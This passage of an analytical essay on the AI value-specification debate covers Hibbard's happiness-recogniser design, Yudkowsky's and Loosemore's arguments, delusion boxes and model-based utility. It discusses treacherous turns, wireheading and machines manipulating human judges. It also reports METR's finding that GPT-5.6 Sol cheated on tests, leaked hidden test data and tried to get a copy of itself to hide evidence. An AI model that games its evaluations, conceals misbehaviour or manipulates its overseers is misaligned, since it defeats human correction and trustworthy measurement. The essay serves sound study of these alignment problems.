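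While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing things that people like. Its recogniser may contain the rule about upturned mouths, but the machine can't yet make molecular smiley faces, so the rule does no damage and nobody corrects it. Later the machine acquires its own factories and can make any number of these faces. If the recogniser is still learning, the programmers can frown at what they see, but Yudkowsky expects the smiley faces to outnumber and outweigh their frowns. If the recogniser has stopped learning, the programmers would have to change the machine's code, and he doubts that anyone could do that to a superhuman machine without its consent.

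His 2003 message also raises the more sinister possibility that the machine already plans to replace people but waits because it expects to lose. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence*. To wait on purpose, the machine has to understand that its programmers would stop it. A machine with a bad rule that is harmless for now because it has no factories need not know anything about its programmers.

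Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a machine that adds up smiles would have a strong motive to wait. Suppose it can make all eight billion people score 10 every year for ten years, and that this wins it the freedom to build a quintillion mannequins the next year. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, that year of mannequins adds about 12 million times as much to the total as the ten years of human happiness before it. The people's smiles hardly affect the total, but the machine needs their trust to be able to build the mannequins.

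But testers can look for these errors before any factories exist. They can show the recogniser a drawn smiley face, a doll, a portrait or a sculpture, check the score, and correct the recogniser wherever it goes wrong. This weakens the claim that the errors stay hidden, at least for errors that someone has thought of. A machine that searches for the highest score will also try cases that nobody has thought of, and the tests provide little evidence about those.

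### The army's tank classifier

Both the chapter and the essay illustrate the argument with a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. In Yudkowsky's telling, the researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it classified all the remaining photographs correctly. But in the Pentagon's own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

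The story shows why a test on fresh data may not be enough. The researchers held back half of their photographs for testing, but those came from the same days as the training photographs and had the same flaw. Yudkowsky fears the same problem with a recogniser of happiness, because it is both trained and tested before the machine is powerful.

In his message of 12 June 2006 to Hibbard, he also imagined the reverse case, in which the researchers wanted a detector of cloudy days, trained a slightly different network on the same photographs with the same labels, and found to their dismay that it had learned to detect tanks. Because the photographs fit both versions, only the researchers' intentions determine which result is a failure.

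The events probably never happened. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had never found an original source. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks*, thought a collection of tank images might be the source, but then found a printed version of the story from 1992, too early to be based on those images. That version is by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who call the story a "legend".

Gwern Branwen collected dozens of versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found that almost every detail varies. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the events take place anywhere from the 1960s to the Gulf War. In Dreyfus's version the tanks appear in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud, the reverse of Yudkowsky's. One man remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network.

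Branwen traces the tank story to a question at a conference. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky about a talk he had heard in Los Angeles some fifty years earlier, on a network that detected tanks in pictures. Fredkin had suggested at the talk that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Philco-Ford ran a real project of this kind in 1962 and 1963. Laveen Kanal, who worked on it, recalled that the method worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports, so the researchers could not publish their results. Branwen suspects that Fredkin's suggestion was later retold as fact, and notes that the project's image processing may already have removed differences in overall brightness.

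Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need the story to be true. He presented it as a parable that might not be fact, and the fifteen labelled items illustrate the same logical point without any history. In one real case, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whom Branwen quotes, had students photograph insects of 54 kinds in alcohol, one kind at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and his classifier learned to tell the kinds apart by the bubbles instead of the insects.

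But the story is poor evidence of how often this happens. Branwen considers it misleading about modern networks. Developers commonly brighten and darken the training pictures at random, so brightness stops being a useful clue. They also train the networks on many categories from many sources, and few shortcuts work across all of them. Branwen adds that such errors tend to be self-limiting in a system that keeps learning, because each mistake provides a new example for correcting it. Yudkowsky would reply that the correction must come while people can still make it.

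Branwen worries more about systems that have excellent data and the wrong reward. Better data doesn't fix this problem, and a better optimiser makes it worse. In one anecdote he collected, trainers rewarded dolphins for finding trash and dead seagulls in their tank, and the dolphins learned to make trash and hunt live seagulls. The dolphins hadn't mistaken anything for trash, and the trainers' rule worked as written. The wired-up faces and the drugged population are failures of this kind, so they would remain possible even if no network had ever learned to detect the weather instead of military tanks.

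### What the argument proves and what it assumes

Yudkowsky does establish that many rules can fit the same labelled examples. A recogniser that scores perfectly in training may therefore not classify new kinds of cases as its trainers would. Hibbard objected in 2003 that the argument would count against any values grounded in things a machine can detect, and he took this as a reason to distrust the argument. Yudkowsky accepted in 2006 that his reasons were general, but thought this made the problem serious.

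Underdetermination alone doesn't imply a galaxy of smiley faces, because the recogniser could still happen to learn the right rule, or learn a wrong rule that never matters. To predict that outcome, Yudkowsky must also assume a strong search, a recogniser that people can't correct in time, and a machine with great power.

A strong search matters because a weak optimiser may never find the odd cases. A household robot that chooses between telling a joke and clearing the gutters won't build mannequins, however highly its recogniser would score them. Hibbard's machine simulates the future and picks the plans with the best forecast, so it searches well beyond what anyone has tried. Designers can't just remove this ability, because it also makes the machine useful. Yudkowsky observes in his chapter that someone who wants a chess program to play better than they do has to let it search for moves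 they can't predict.

Yudkowsky's objection is weaker where it assumes a fixed recogniser. The 2001 paragraph he quotes does describe one, but by June 2006 Hibbard had repudiated it in favour of a recogniser that keeps learning from people's agreement, and had asked Yudkowsky to criticise that version instead. Yudkowsky declined, mainly because the old paragraph was a clearer introduction for outside readers, and offered to add a footnote. He also had an argument against the newer version. If agreement is the signal, the machine can build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!", or things resembling programmers who declare that hydrogen atoms are happy. This works only if the machine can produce false agreement faster than real people can object, so his conclusion depends more on the machine's power under the newer design.

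The machine needs more power in some scenarios than in others. Covering a galaxy in smiley faces takes molecular factories and spacecraft, and paralysing every human face takes control over everybody. Drugging the water supply takes a chemist and access to a reservoir. To earn the reward without helping anyone, the machine may only need to play a video of laughing people in front of its own camera.

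## Would an intelligent machine be fooled?

Yudkowsky's distinction between discrimination and classification answers Hibbard's wording, but Hibbard had a better argument than his wording suggests. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accuses Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming that a machine is intelligent enough to control a galaxy but so unintelligent that it can't tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He concludes that Yudkowsky preferred drama to reason.

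### The charge of contradiction

On 7 June 2006, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. The army's tank network was a failure of intelligence, because it didn't work. A machine that filled the galaxy with smiley faces would be a failure of friendliness, but a very strange one, because it would have learned physics, engineering and how to defeat everybody who resisted it, yet still be very bad at recognising people. Hibbard thought it absurd that its learning would fail only at that task.

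Two days earlier, Hibbard had also argued that once people can build a superintelligence, they will be able to build recognisers more accurate than any human, and a molecular smiley face won't fool those. If he is right, designers never have to give a powerful machine a primitive recogniser.

Hibbard did not accept Yudkowsky's choice of learning algorithm. He explained on 15 June that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem, and that many algorithms might solve it. He counted evolution as reinforcement learning, since survival reinforces mutations, and science too, since successful predictions reinforce theories. One bad network is therefore weak evidence of what a better learner would do. Yudkowsky had said that reinforcement learning, as he understood it, was inadequate for intelligence. Hibbard replied that if so, the machine poses no threat and its friendliness doesn't matter.

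This demand for a general argument is fair. But Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard could always appeal to a different algorithm that avoided the problem in some unspecified way. Hibbard replied that human brains already solve the problem.

### The argument from consensus

Yudkowsky showed with his two datasets that several rules can fit the same labels. People face the same difficulty and mostly overcome it. A child sees a limited number of faces and hears a limited number of words, yet grows up to agree with nearly everyone about which things are human.

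Hibbard's best reply starts from the fact that people constantly rely on shared classifications and agree well enough to know what others mean. He argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them when it learns classifications. He concedes that some cases are ambiguous and that no machine will match everybody, but it only has to stay within the range of human opinion, and nobody thinks a molecular smiley face is a person.

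Hibbard's argument depends on what the machine is rewarded for as well as on its intelligence, which makes it better than the charge of contradiction. But people agree much more about who is human than about who is happy. Even the experts who rated the generated portraits often disagreed. For many faces, a machine could give very different scores and still stay within the range of human opinion.

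Suppose an actor pretends to be happy and fools every human judge. A recogniser rewarded for agreeing with the judges loses reward if it sees through the act. Rewarding agreement therefore trains the recogniser to predict human judgements, including mistaken ones. If it becomes more perceptive than the judges, training will still push its scores towards theirs.

In the 2004 version of the design, which Hibbard quoted to Yudkowsky, the judges are the people whom the machine currently recognises as human. The definition of "human" can therefore change as people change, perhaps into machine form, but one error can also lead to another. If the recogniser accepts a talking doll as a person, the doll's agreement counts when the recogniser learns what a person is. As with Yudkowsky's chirping speakers, the outcome then depends on whether real people can object fast enough.

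### Loosemore's nanny

Eight years later, Richard Loosemore defended Hibbard in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The title refers to a scenario by the psychologist Gary Marcus, in which a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everybody on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Loosemore also discusses a version from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, in which the machine rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars.

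Loosemore finds a "glaring inconsistency" in the idea of a superintelligent machine that believes benevolence might mean forcing people into something violently against their will. If a person suggested the jars as the best route to universal happiness, most of us would question their sanity. Loosemore thinks it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it makes the same suggestion.

Loosemore argues mainly from what the machine knows about itself. Any intelligent machine will know that some of its concepts have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors, that it has to cut its searches short and that new information may overturn its beliefs. If its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan conflicts with what they intended and must result from a design error, it therefore has good reason to believe them. Loosemore says the scenario makes sense only if the machine answers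 "I don't care."

Loosemore calls the assumption behind that answer the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", meaning that the machine can't consider that the reasoning behind its conclusions went wrong. But a machine that treated all of its conclusions this way would do everything else badly too. He has argued elsewhere that a machine so confused about pleasure would also be confused about which end of a weapon to point at its enemy, and would never become powerful.

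Loosemore blames the scenarios on an old picture of AI, in which a machine manipulates explicit statements and maximises one explicit measure of utility. He prefers "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. A weak constraint is one that the system can violate, but with a penalty. The jars would conflict with thousands of things the machine knows about people, all of which would count against the plan. He observes that about seven billion human minds work by relaxation, while no machine of the older kind has reached human level.

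This is a serious point about design, because a goal spread over thousands of constraints has no single formula to get wrong. But human minds also reach terrible conclusions. One critic of Loosemore pointed to people who sincerely want humanity to die out, and argued that a machine could weigh its constraints as they do. Loosemore replied that a huge number of ethical constraints would have to disappear for that to happen. The critic answered that the ethical constraints could remain and still be outweighed by others.

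In a 2014 essay, Loosemore predicted that a machine with such a contradictory design would notice the problem and modify itself to be safe. A later version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, claims only that the modified machine would be less unstable and "(probably) safer", which is a much weaker assurance for anyone relying on the prediction.

### The genie that knows

Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered this line of argument in 2013 with the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. If someone wishes for their values to be fulfilled and the result is horrible, they may think the genie was too stupid to understand, too weak to deliver or malicious. Bensinger adds the possibility that the genie understood the wish perfectly but acted on a different goal.

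Contraception is the standard example. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, in a passage quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), observes that people who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for don't suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent. The example is especially awkward for Hibbard because he counts evolution as reinforcement learning, so by his own account reinforcement learning has already produced intelligent minds that know what it rewarded and often pursue something else.

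Bensinger's point also answers Loosemore's argument about fallibility. Suppose the machine calculates that the jars will produce a billion smiles. If they will actually produce only a thousand, it has reason to find out, because its plan is worse than it thought. But if they will produce a billion and the programmers are horrified, the machine has made no error by the standard it uses to choose plans. It can accept everything the programmers say about their intentions and still answer "I don't care", without believing itself infallible.

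It is difficult to make a machine do what people mean, because programmers have to build this goal into an early system, before it can understand the instruction. They must choose some sign of what people mean, and the system will pursue that sign as it develops. Later it will understand exactly how the sign differs from what the programmers wanted, but by then they may have no way to change its goal.

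Loosemore considers a machine programmed to check its plans with the programmers. Yudkowsky had warned that such a machine might rewire their brains until they approved, and Loosemore asks why it would do that before asking them. Loosemore is right if the machine may not act without permission, because rewiring anybody without permission would break that rule. But Yudkowsky was describing a machine whose goal is to maximise the programmers' satisfaction, and rewiring them is one way to achieve that.

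Intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, so the inconsistency Loosemore describes is only apparent. This objection doesn't undermine his preference for systems without a single score, but that preference doesn't help Hibbard, because the reward in Hibbard's machine is a single score.

### Two models of happiness in one machine

Much of this dispute comes from confusing two models of happiness that the machine may contain. One is the recogniser $f$, which designers install early on and which supplies the reward. The other is part of the machine's world model, its learned picture of how things work and what its actions will lead to. The world model keeps improving, and eventually includes a very good account of what people mean by happiness.

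Take Hibbard's scale from −10 to 10 and a machine with two plans:

| Plan | Score the recogniser will return | Score people would give if they knew everything |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the town's hospital | 6 | 6 |
| Play a video of laughing people to the camera | 10 | 0 |

Suppose the world model predicts both columns perfectly. The machine then knows that the video makes nobody happier. But it chooses the plan $p$ with the highest value of

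$$\mathbb{E}[\,f(x)\mid p\,]$$

which is the score it expects the recogniser to return for the sensor record $x$ if it carries out the plan. The last column doesn't appear in this formula, so the machine plays the video. A better world model doesn't help. It may even do harm, since a less capable machine might never have thought of the video.

The machine can be brilliant and still play the video, because nothing has fooled it. Loosemore's argument is about the world model, and Bensinger's reply defeats it. Hibbard, though, was mostly talking about the recogniser. He expected designers to have one whose scores match the last column, and a machine with that recogniser would improve the hospital. The reply that the genie knows but doesn't care therefore does not address his claim that designers can teach the machine what to care about from the start.

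This confusion came up in the online discussion of *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), which lists weaknesses in the argument that superhuman AI endangers humanity. One commenter complained that Hibbard's critics kept confusing two ways for a machine to learn human values. Hibbard wanted to train a model of happiness before the machine became intelligent and make that model the machine's goal. A machine can also pick up human values later while learning about the world, but Hibbard never claimed that this would make it care about them.

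The opposing commenter was exasperated, having explained for a decade that the AI will know what people want and won't care. He eventually separated three difficulties: first, weak systems can't learn a concept as subtle as happiness; second, by the time a system is strong enough to learn it, people may no longer control its training; and third, even when the concept is clear, nobody knows how to make a system pursue it. Hibbard's defender found the first uncontroversial and accepted the second, but thought the third was confused, because a designer who has a model of the right concept can simply train the machine to maximise the model's output. The defender still didn't expect Hibbard's 2001 plan to work as written.

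Yudkowsky's wording is compatible with both readings. A third participant quoted *Magical Categories*, where he calls the real problem "one of communication", meaning that training data can't fully convey a category such as "good". If that is the problem, how much a system can learn from examples matters a great deal.

The same essay mocks the idea of making a chess program by training a network on winning and losing games. Programs now learn to play very well in roughly this way, although most also search through possible moves. Without any search, one of the networks in the Go program AlphaGo won 85% of its games against a strong open-source program. Learning from examples went much further than Yudkowsky expected in 2008, which gives Hibbard's view some support, even though happiness, unlike a game, has no final score to learn from.

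### What language models changed

GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, could answer everyday moral questions sensibly and usually did what a user intended. Barnett argues that this should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic about what he calls the value identification problem, which is to produce a function that rates how good any outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person would. He doesn't claim they predicted that AI would fail to understand human values.

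A system that merely understands human values doesn't solve the problem of specifying a function that rates how good an outcome is, because it might lie about those values or say nothing. GPT-4 states its judgements openly, so Barnett expected that people would soon be able to describe or show an outcome to a model of this kind, ask whether it was good, and use the answer as the rating. Getting a powerful system to care about maximising that function would remain a separate problem. He thinks MIRI used to consider both problems hard.

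Barnett has good evidence that the first one once looked hard. In a 2016 paper, Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a talk the next year, he used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse has a magic broom fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this fairly realistic for fictional AI. Barnett doesn't expect systems like GPT-4 to fail at tasks like this.

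According to Barnett, who warns that his summary may be unfair to them, Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger reply that the argument was always about making an AI care. In his account, they say that choosing the right values is perhaps 1% of the problem, and that the rest is getting the machine to pursue any chosen goal at all. Soares has written that he had long seen this as the largest part of the problem, so the reply isn't new. But it doesn't account for the older passages about how hard values are to specify.

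Timing mattered to the older view. In 2010 Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to the remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If so, a machine that could explain happiness would arrive only shortly before one that could take over, leaving almost no time to use the explanation. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect systems to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before those systems could match people at science.

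This supports Hibbard's consistent view that the machine should learn its values from people. If a current language model that accepts images replaced the recogniser, it would very probably answer no when asked whether a molecular drawing of a smile is a happy person. It would probably also reject a paralysed face and a warehouse of mannequins if somebody described them honestly. Training on human judgements is no longer likely to produce the rule about upturned mouths, and people have models that reject this rule while they can still correct a machine.

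The language model doesn't have to be perfect. Barnett points out that Yudkowsky's own essays describe the task as capturing the judgements a person would make, so it seems unfair to demand superhuman moral insight now. But several people who answered Barnett thought that a more powerful search requires a more accurate model. A model can be right about every outcome that people normally consider and still be wrong about one that a much stronger optimiser finds, and that optimiser's search will favour outcomes that the model greatly overrates. Barnett's evidence comes from ordinary questions, so it can't rule out such errors.

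### A model that games its tests

Current systems let us check whether competence and misbehaviour go together, at least in software. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a person if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that would each take a person between a few minutes and a day.

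METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as expected. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

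The cheating made the result almost meaningless. METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Excluding them gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR trusts none of these numbers, but other evidence leads it to think that the model isn't far beyond its competitors.

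Anyone who thinks a capable system won't game its score has to explain this case. The model can do software work that takes people hours, and it used some of the same skill to find the hidden answer. It presumably didn't mistake the answer file for a solution of its own. It is also a neural network whose individual elements have no clear meaning, so it is closer to Loosemore's swarm than to the logical machine he criticised, and this kind of design evidently doesn't prevent gaming.

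But METR doesn't report asking the model what each task was for, so the evaluation isn't a clean test of whether the model knew the purpose and didn't care about it. The model may sometimes have thought the user wanted a high score, and METR says that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Evidence of concealment makes misunderstanding less plausible as a full explanation. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought nobody would object.

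OpenAI doesn't dispute the general finding. In its system card, the document that accompanies a release, it admits "instances of the model cheating on tasks", as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

The evaluation also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a machine with the wrong goal works well until it has the power to do something terrible. This model misbehaved openly, and people caught it. METR finds that fairly reassuring because it thinks OpenAI's monitoring would probably also reveal more dangerous tendencies. It credits OpenAI with not training the model to make its written reasoning look good, which would have rewarded it for hiding its intentions there. METR adds that future models that seem to behave much better may only have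 learned to avoid detection.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved many of the tasks in METR's test honestly, so it doesn't behave like a machine that only maximises one number. The score in that test isn't the reward from the model's training either. Training may have rewarded passing tests, and that behaviour may have carried over, but METR's results don't establish this.

### Making the understanding the goal

A better experiment would ask one copy of a model what a task is for and whether a shortcut would serve that purpose, then give a fresh copy the task with the shortcut available. If the first copy can't identify what is wrong with the shortcut, that is a failure of intelligence in Hibbard's sense. If the first copy explains the problem correctly and the second takes the shortcut anyway, Bensinger is right about that model. If the second copy reliably does the task as intended, even when the shortcut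 earns a higher reward and it believes nobody is watching, Hibbard and Loosemore have the evidence they need, at least up to that level of ability.

For Hibbard's purpose, designers would also have to turn the model's understanding of happiness into the machine's goal. The simplest way is to show a language model each outcome, ask how well the people in it are doing, and use the answer as the reward. This is easy to set up, as Hibbard's defender in the discussion of Grace's list rightly says, but it rewards the machine for the model's answer, which depends on the images and descriptions the model receives. The machine that played a video to its camera could play the same video to the language model.

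Even if the model's answers are accurate, training might produce a policy that pursues something else that earned the same rewards. Contraception again illustrates the risk. For most of human history, human desires led to children without being desires for children, so people using contraception can satisfy many of those desires without having children. Somebody therefore has to check both that the model's judgement stays correct on the outcomes a strong search finds, and that the trained system is aiming at what the model judges.

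The second check is harder because a system whose goal is to promote happiness may behave the same way under inspection as one whose goal is to pass the inspection. METR says the usual pre-release evaluation can't establish whether a model has merely become better at evading its monitors, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

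## Attempts to repair the design

In 2004 Hibbard changed the design to let the recogniser keep learning. In 2012 he defined the machine's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its sensor readings, and by 2014 he had replaced happiness with human values in general. With these changes together, the machine no longer gains anything by playing a video of laughing people to its own camera. But its behaviour now depends on a learned model of people that has to be very accurate.

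### A recogniser that keeps learning

In the 2004 design, Hibbard divides the machine's learning into two parts. One part learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and earns its reward when the humans it currently recognises agree with it. The other part learns how to act, and earns its reward from happiness as the recogniser currently scores it. In the notation used earlier, the acting part's reward is

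$$r_{t+1} = f_t(x_{t+1})$$

The recogniser $f_t$ now carries a time because it keeps changing.

Hibbard gave up fixed recognition because he expected the world to change, especially once intelligent machines were at work in it. A year later he specified that technology would modify people themselves, through biology or prosthetic machinery. Suppose a fire destroys a woman's face and voice, and surgeons give her artificial ones. If a fixed recogniser doesn't accept the new face as human, her happiness no longer counts towards the machine's score, and the machine has no reason to help her. It may even have a reason to keep contented people from having the same operation, because their happiness would stop counting too.

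In June 2006 Hibbard still wasn't sure that fixed recognition had to end badly. He imagined a machine that realises people would be happier in new physical forms if it could still recognise them, and so modifies itself. If the machine would do this anyway, he thought, designers might as well build in relearning from the start. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he was predicting what he himself would do in the machine's place.

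Yudkowsky was right, and Hibbard's later work supports him. In 2012 Hibbard argued that, under some common assumptions, a machine that could rewrite its own goal would choose not to. A machine with a fixed recogniser doesn't count the happiness of people it doesn't recognise, so by its own standard it gains nothing from learning to recognise them. This strengthens the case for designing relearning in from the beginning, since the machine wouldn't add it later.

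Relearning is an important improvement because the designers no longer have to foresee every strange case before they switch the machine on. If the recogniser gives a drawn smiley face a high score, people can disagree, and the recogniser loses reward until it changes.

### Who counts as human

Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the two designs, because his chirping speakers would counterfeit agreement as easily as smiley faces counterfeit smiles.

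Hibbard could answer that a speaker's agreement doesn't count because a speaker isn't human. But the recogniser is what classifies things as human, so this defence works only if the recogniser already classifies speakers correctly.

Hibbard doesn't say how to count agreement, so this example assumes a simple majority. A machine serves 100 people, and its recogniser wrongly accepts ten talking dolls that always vote to keep dolls in. The people outvote the dolls and correct the recogniser. If it had accepted 101 dolls before anybody voted, the dolls would have won that vote and every later one. Both resulting groups are stable because a majority of each endorses its membership. Agreement shows that the recogniser and its judges are consistent with each other, but both can still be wrong.

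A majority can also vote people out. If 60 of the 100 vote that the other 40 aren't human, the remaining 60 may agree with the recogniser perfectly, and nobody who objects has a vote. Requiring unanimity would prevent this, since the 40 would refuse to expel themselves, but then a single doll admitted by mistake could never be removed.

Democracies have a similar circularity, because existing voters and their representatives decide who else may vote. Hibbard's machine starts with an electorate of real people. That is probably enough to keep the dolls out if the machine is weak, but it may not be if the machine can manufacture voters by the billion.

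Relearning also lets people's opinions determine the score, which gives the machine a reason to change those opinions. The 2001 design didn't have this problem. Suppose the people in a town score 4 on Hibbard's scale from −10 to 10. The machine could spend a year building parks, which would raise the score to 6. Or it could spend the year persuading everyone that a placid expression is a sign of deep happiness. The recogniser would learn from their agreement and score the same faces at 9, so persuasion would bring the acting part more reward than building parks.

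Hibbard told Yudkowsky that the newer design was "more likely" to produce a friendly machine, but that he didn't think anyone could prove a machine would stay friendly forever. He also said he would intervene if somebody tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper.

### The delusion box

A machine can also tamper with its own senses instead of people's opinions. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau modelled this mathematically as a "delusion box". In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) set out to design a machine that wouldn't use the box.

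At each step, the agent sends the world an ordinary action together with a small program $d$. The world sends back an observation $o_e$, but the agent receives

$$o = d(o_e)$$

If $d$ changes nothing, the agent sees what is there. If $d$ turns every observation into a laughing crowd, it sees a laughing crowd. Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent, which differ in what they try to maximise:

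| Agent | What earns a high score | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A high reward, which arrives as part of the observation | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting the next observation correctly | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Histories that it considered improbable | Not consistently |

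The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because it can easily predict the output of a program it supplied itself. The knowledge-seeking agent seeks observations it can't predict, so it soon has little reason to use the box.

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let rewards run from 0 to 1 and let $P$ be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists. If it exists, using it brings a reward of 1 every time, so trying to use it is worth at least $P$ on average. Let $r$ be the average reward the agent can earn without the box, in a world that has one. Ignoring the box is then worth at most $rP + (1-P)$, since the agent can't earn more than 1 even if there is no box. The agent will use the box if

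$$P > rP + (1-P), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, the agent needs to be more than 67% sure that the box exists, and with $r = 0.9$, about 91% sure. It can reach either level by exploring. Ring and Orseau write their arguments formally, but Hibbard notes that the arguments are not complete proofs.

The delusion box argument doesn't depend on how the agent makes its predictions, so it also covers AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that Marcus Hutter defined and showed to be optimal, though no computer could run it. A better understanding of the world doesn't protect an agent from the delusion box if its goal is defined by its observations.

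### Valuing the world instead of the signal

Hibbard based his solution on how he thought about his dogs. He couldn't see them as he wrote, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and he believed they were resting because he couldn't hear them. He cared whether they were happy and, without a current observation, used his mental model of them to judge that they were reasonably happy. A film about happy dogs wouldn't have changed this judgement, because he knows that films are make-believe.

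A model-based utility function works the same way. (A utility function is the rule by which an agent rates how things have gone.) The agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations. Hibbard wants the model that best explains the history, with a preference for short programs: of all candidate programs, it maximises $P(h\mid q)\,2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the program's length. The agent then computes

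$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

Each $z$ is one way the hidden state of the world may have developed, according to the model. $P(z \mid h, q)$ is the probability of $z$ given everything the agent has done and seen, and $u_q(h,z)$ is how good $z$ would be. The agent's observations now provide evidence about what it values instead of containing the value itself.

The simpler of Hibbard's two worked examples amounts to predicting the state of a lamp. Every fourth step, a coin toss sets the lamp to on or off, and it stays that way until the next toss. At each step the agent predicts the lamp's next state, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent can also override its sensor to make it show whatever the agent chooses.

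During a training period, the agent learns that the lamp is separate from the sensor reading. If it overrides the sensor for a step or two and then stops, the reading usually goes back to what it was before, so something outside the sensor must have kept the lamp's state.

An agent whose goal was to match the sensor reading would switch on the override, make the reading agree with its bets and score 1 every time. The model-based agent has to match the lamp. If it watches, it is certain of three bets in four and has an even chance on the other, which averages

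$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5}{4} = 0.875$$

With the override on permanently, it loses track of the lamp and averages 0.5. It therefore doesn't blind itself.

The agent in this example wouldn't avoid false signals in every case. Once it has seen the result of a toss, it can infer the lamp's state until the next toss, so it could leave the override on for three steps without losing accuracy. In Hibbard's other example, the hidden state has a 1% chance of changing unexpectedly at every step, so even one step without observing it slightly reduces accuracy.

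Hibbard's general explanation is that such agents need accurate estimates to score well. This is true of bets, but most goals people would give a machine aren't bets. He mentions a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives Smith a 70% chance of being healthy, and a treatment cures 80% of ill people but makes half of healthy people ill. Faking a healthy reading leaves his chance at 70%, because the model takes the faking into account. Treating him without testing lowers it to 59%. Testing him accurately and treating him only if he is ill raises it to 94%.

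So the machine gains nothing from fooling itself and loses information it could use. But if the treatment were harmless, the machine could treat Smith without a test and would lose nothing by not knowing the result.

This improves Hibbard's machine. In the machine's model, improving the hospital makes the townspeople happier and playing a video to the camera doesn't, so the machine improves the hospital. His critics had said that a machine whose goal was a signal would not do this.

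### Finding happiness in the model

The designers have to write the utility function before the machine has learned its model, so they can't point to the part of the model that represents happiness. They have to supply a specification, which the machine then matches to a structure in the model. Hibbard says that a specification may include text, images, sounds, tables of numbers or almost anything else. The specification of a person might be a name and address with some photographs.

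Hibbard distinguishes three situations. If the designers know the environment completely, as in chess, they can program the model and the goal together. If they know nothing about it, they can't define a model-based utility function. The physical world is an intermediate case, because the designers know that it contains people who have health, wealth and happiness, but it is too complex to program in advance. If nothing in the agent's learned model matches the designers' specification, the agent fails or keeps searching.

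Hibbard assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist but doesn't describe them. His examples avoid the difficulty of matching. In the lamp example, the specification is "the environment variable that is observed", and the model contains exactly one such variable.

A specification of happiness would probably match several structures in the model. Photographs of people at a wedding fit a structure for upturned mouths, one for a cheerful mood and one for a life that is going well. Yudkowsky's problem of two rules that fit the same examples now arises inside the model. The machine is somewhat better placed than before, because the right structure is probably among the candidates. A model that predicts people well must contain something like mood, since mood affects what they do next. But the specification still has to pick out the right structure.

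Even a perfect match doesn't prevent the worst scenarios. In both of Hibbard's examples, the agent's actions don't affect the hidden states that matter, so it can hide the lamp from itself but can't switch it on. A real machine can change the things it values. If it values smiles, it can produce real ones by paralysing people's faces, and an accurate model will show them. It can also use the euphoric drug if it values happiness. Hibbard also acknowledges that he has shown only by example, without a general proof, that such agents don't delude themselves.

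### From happiness to human values

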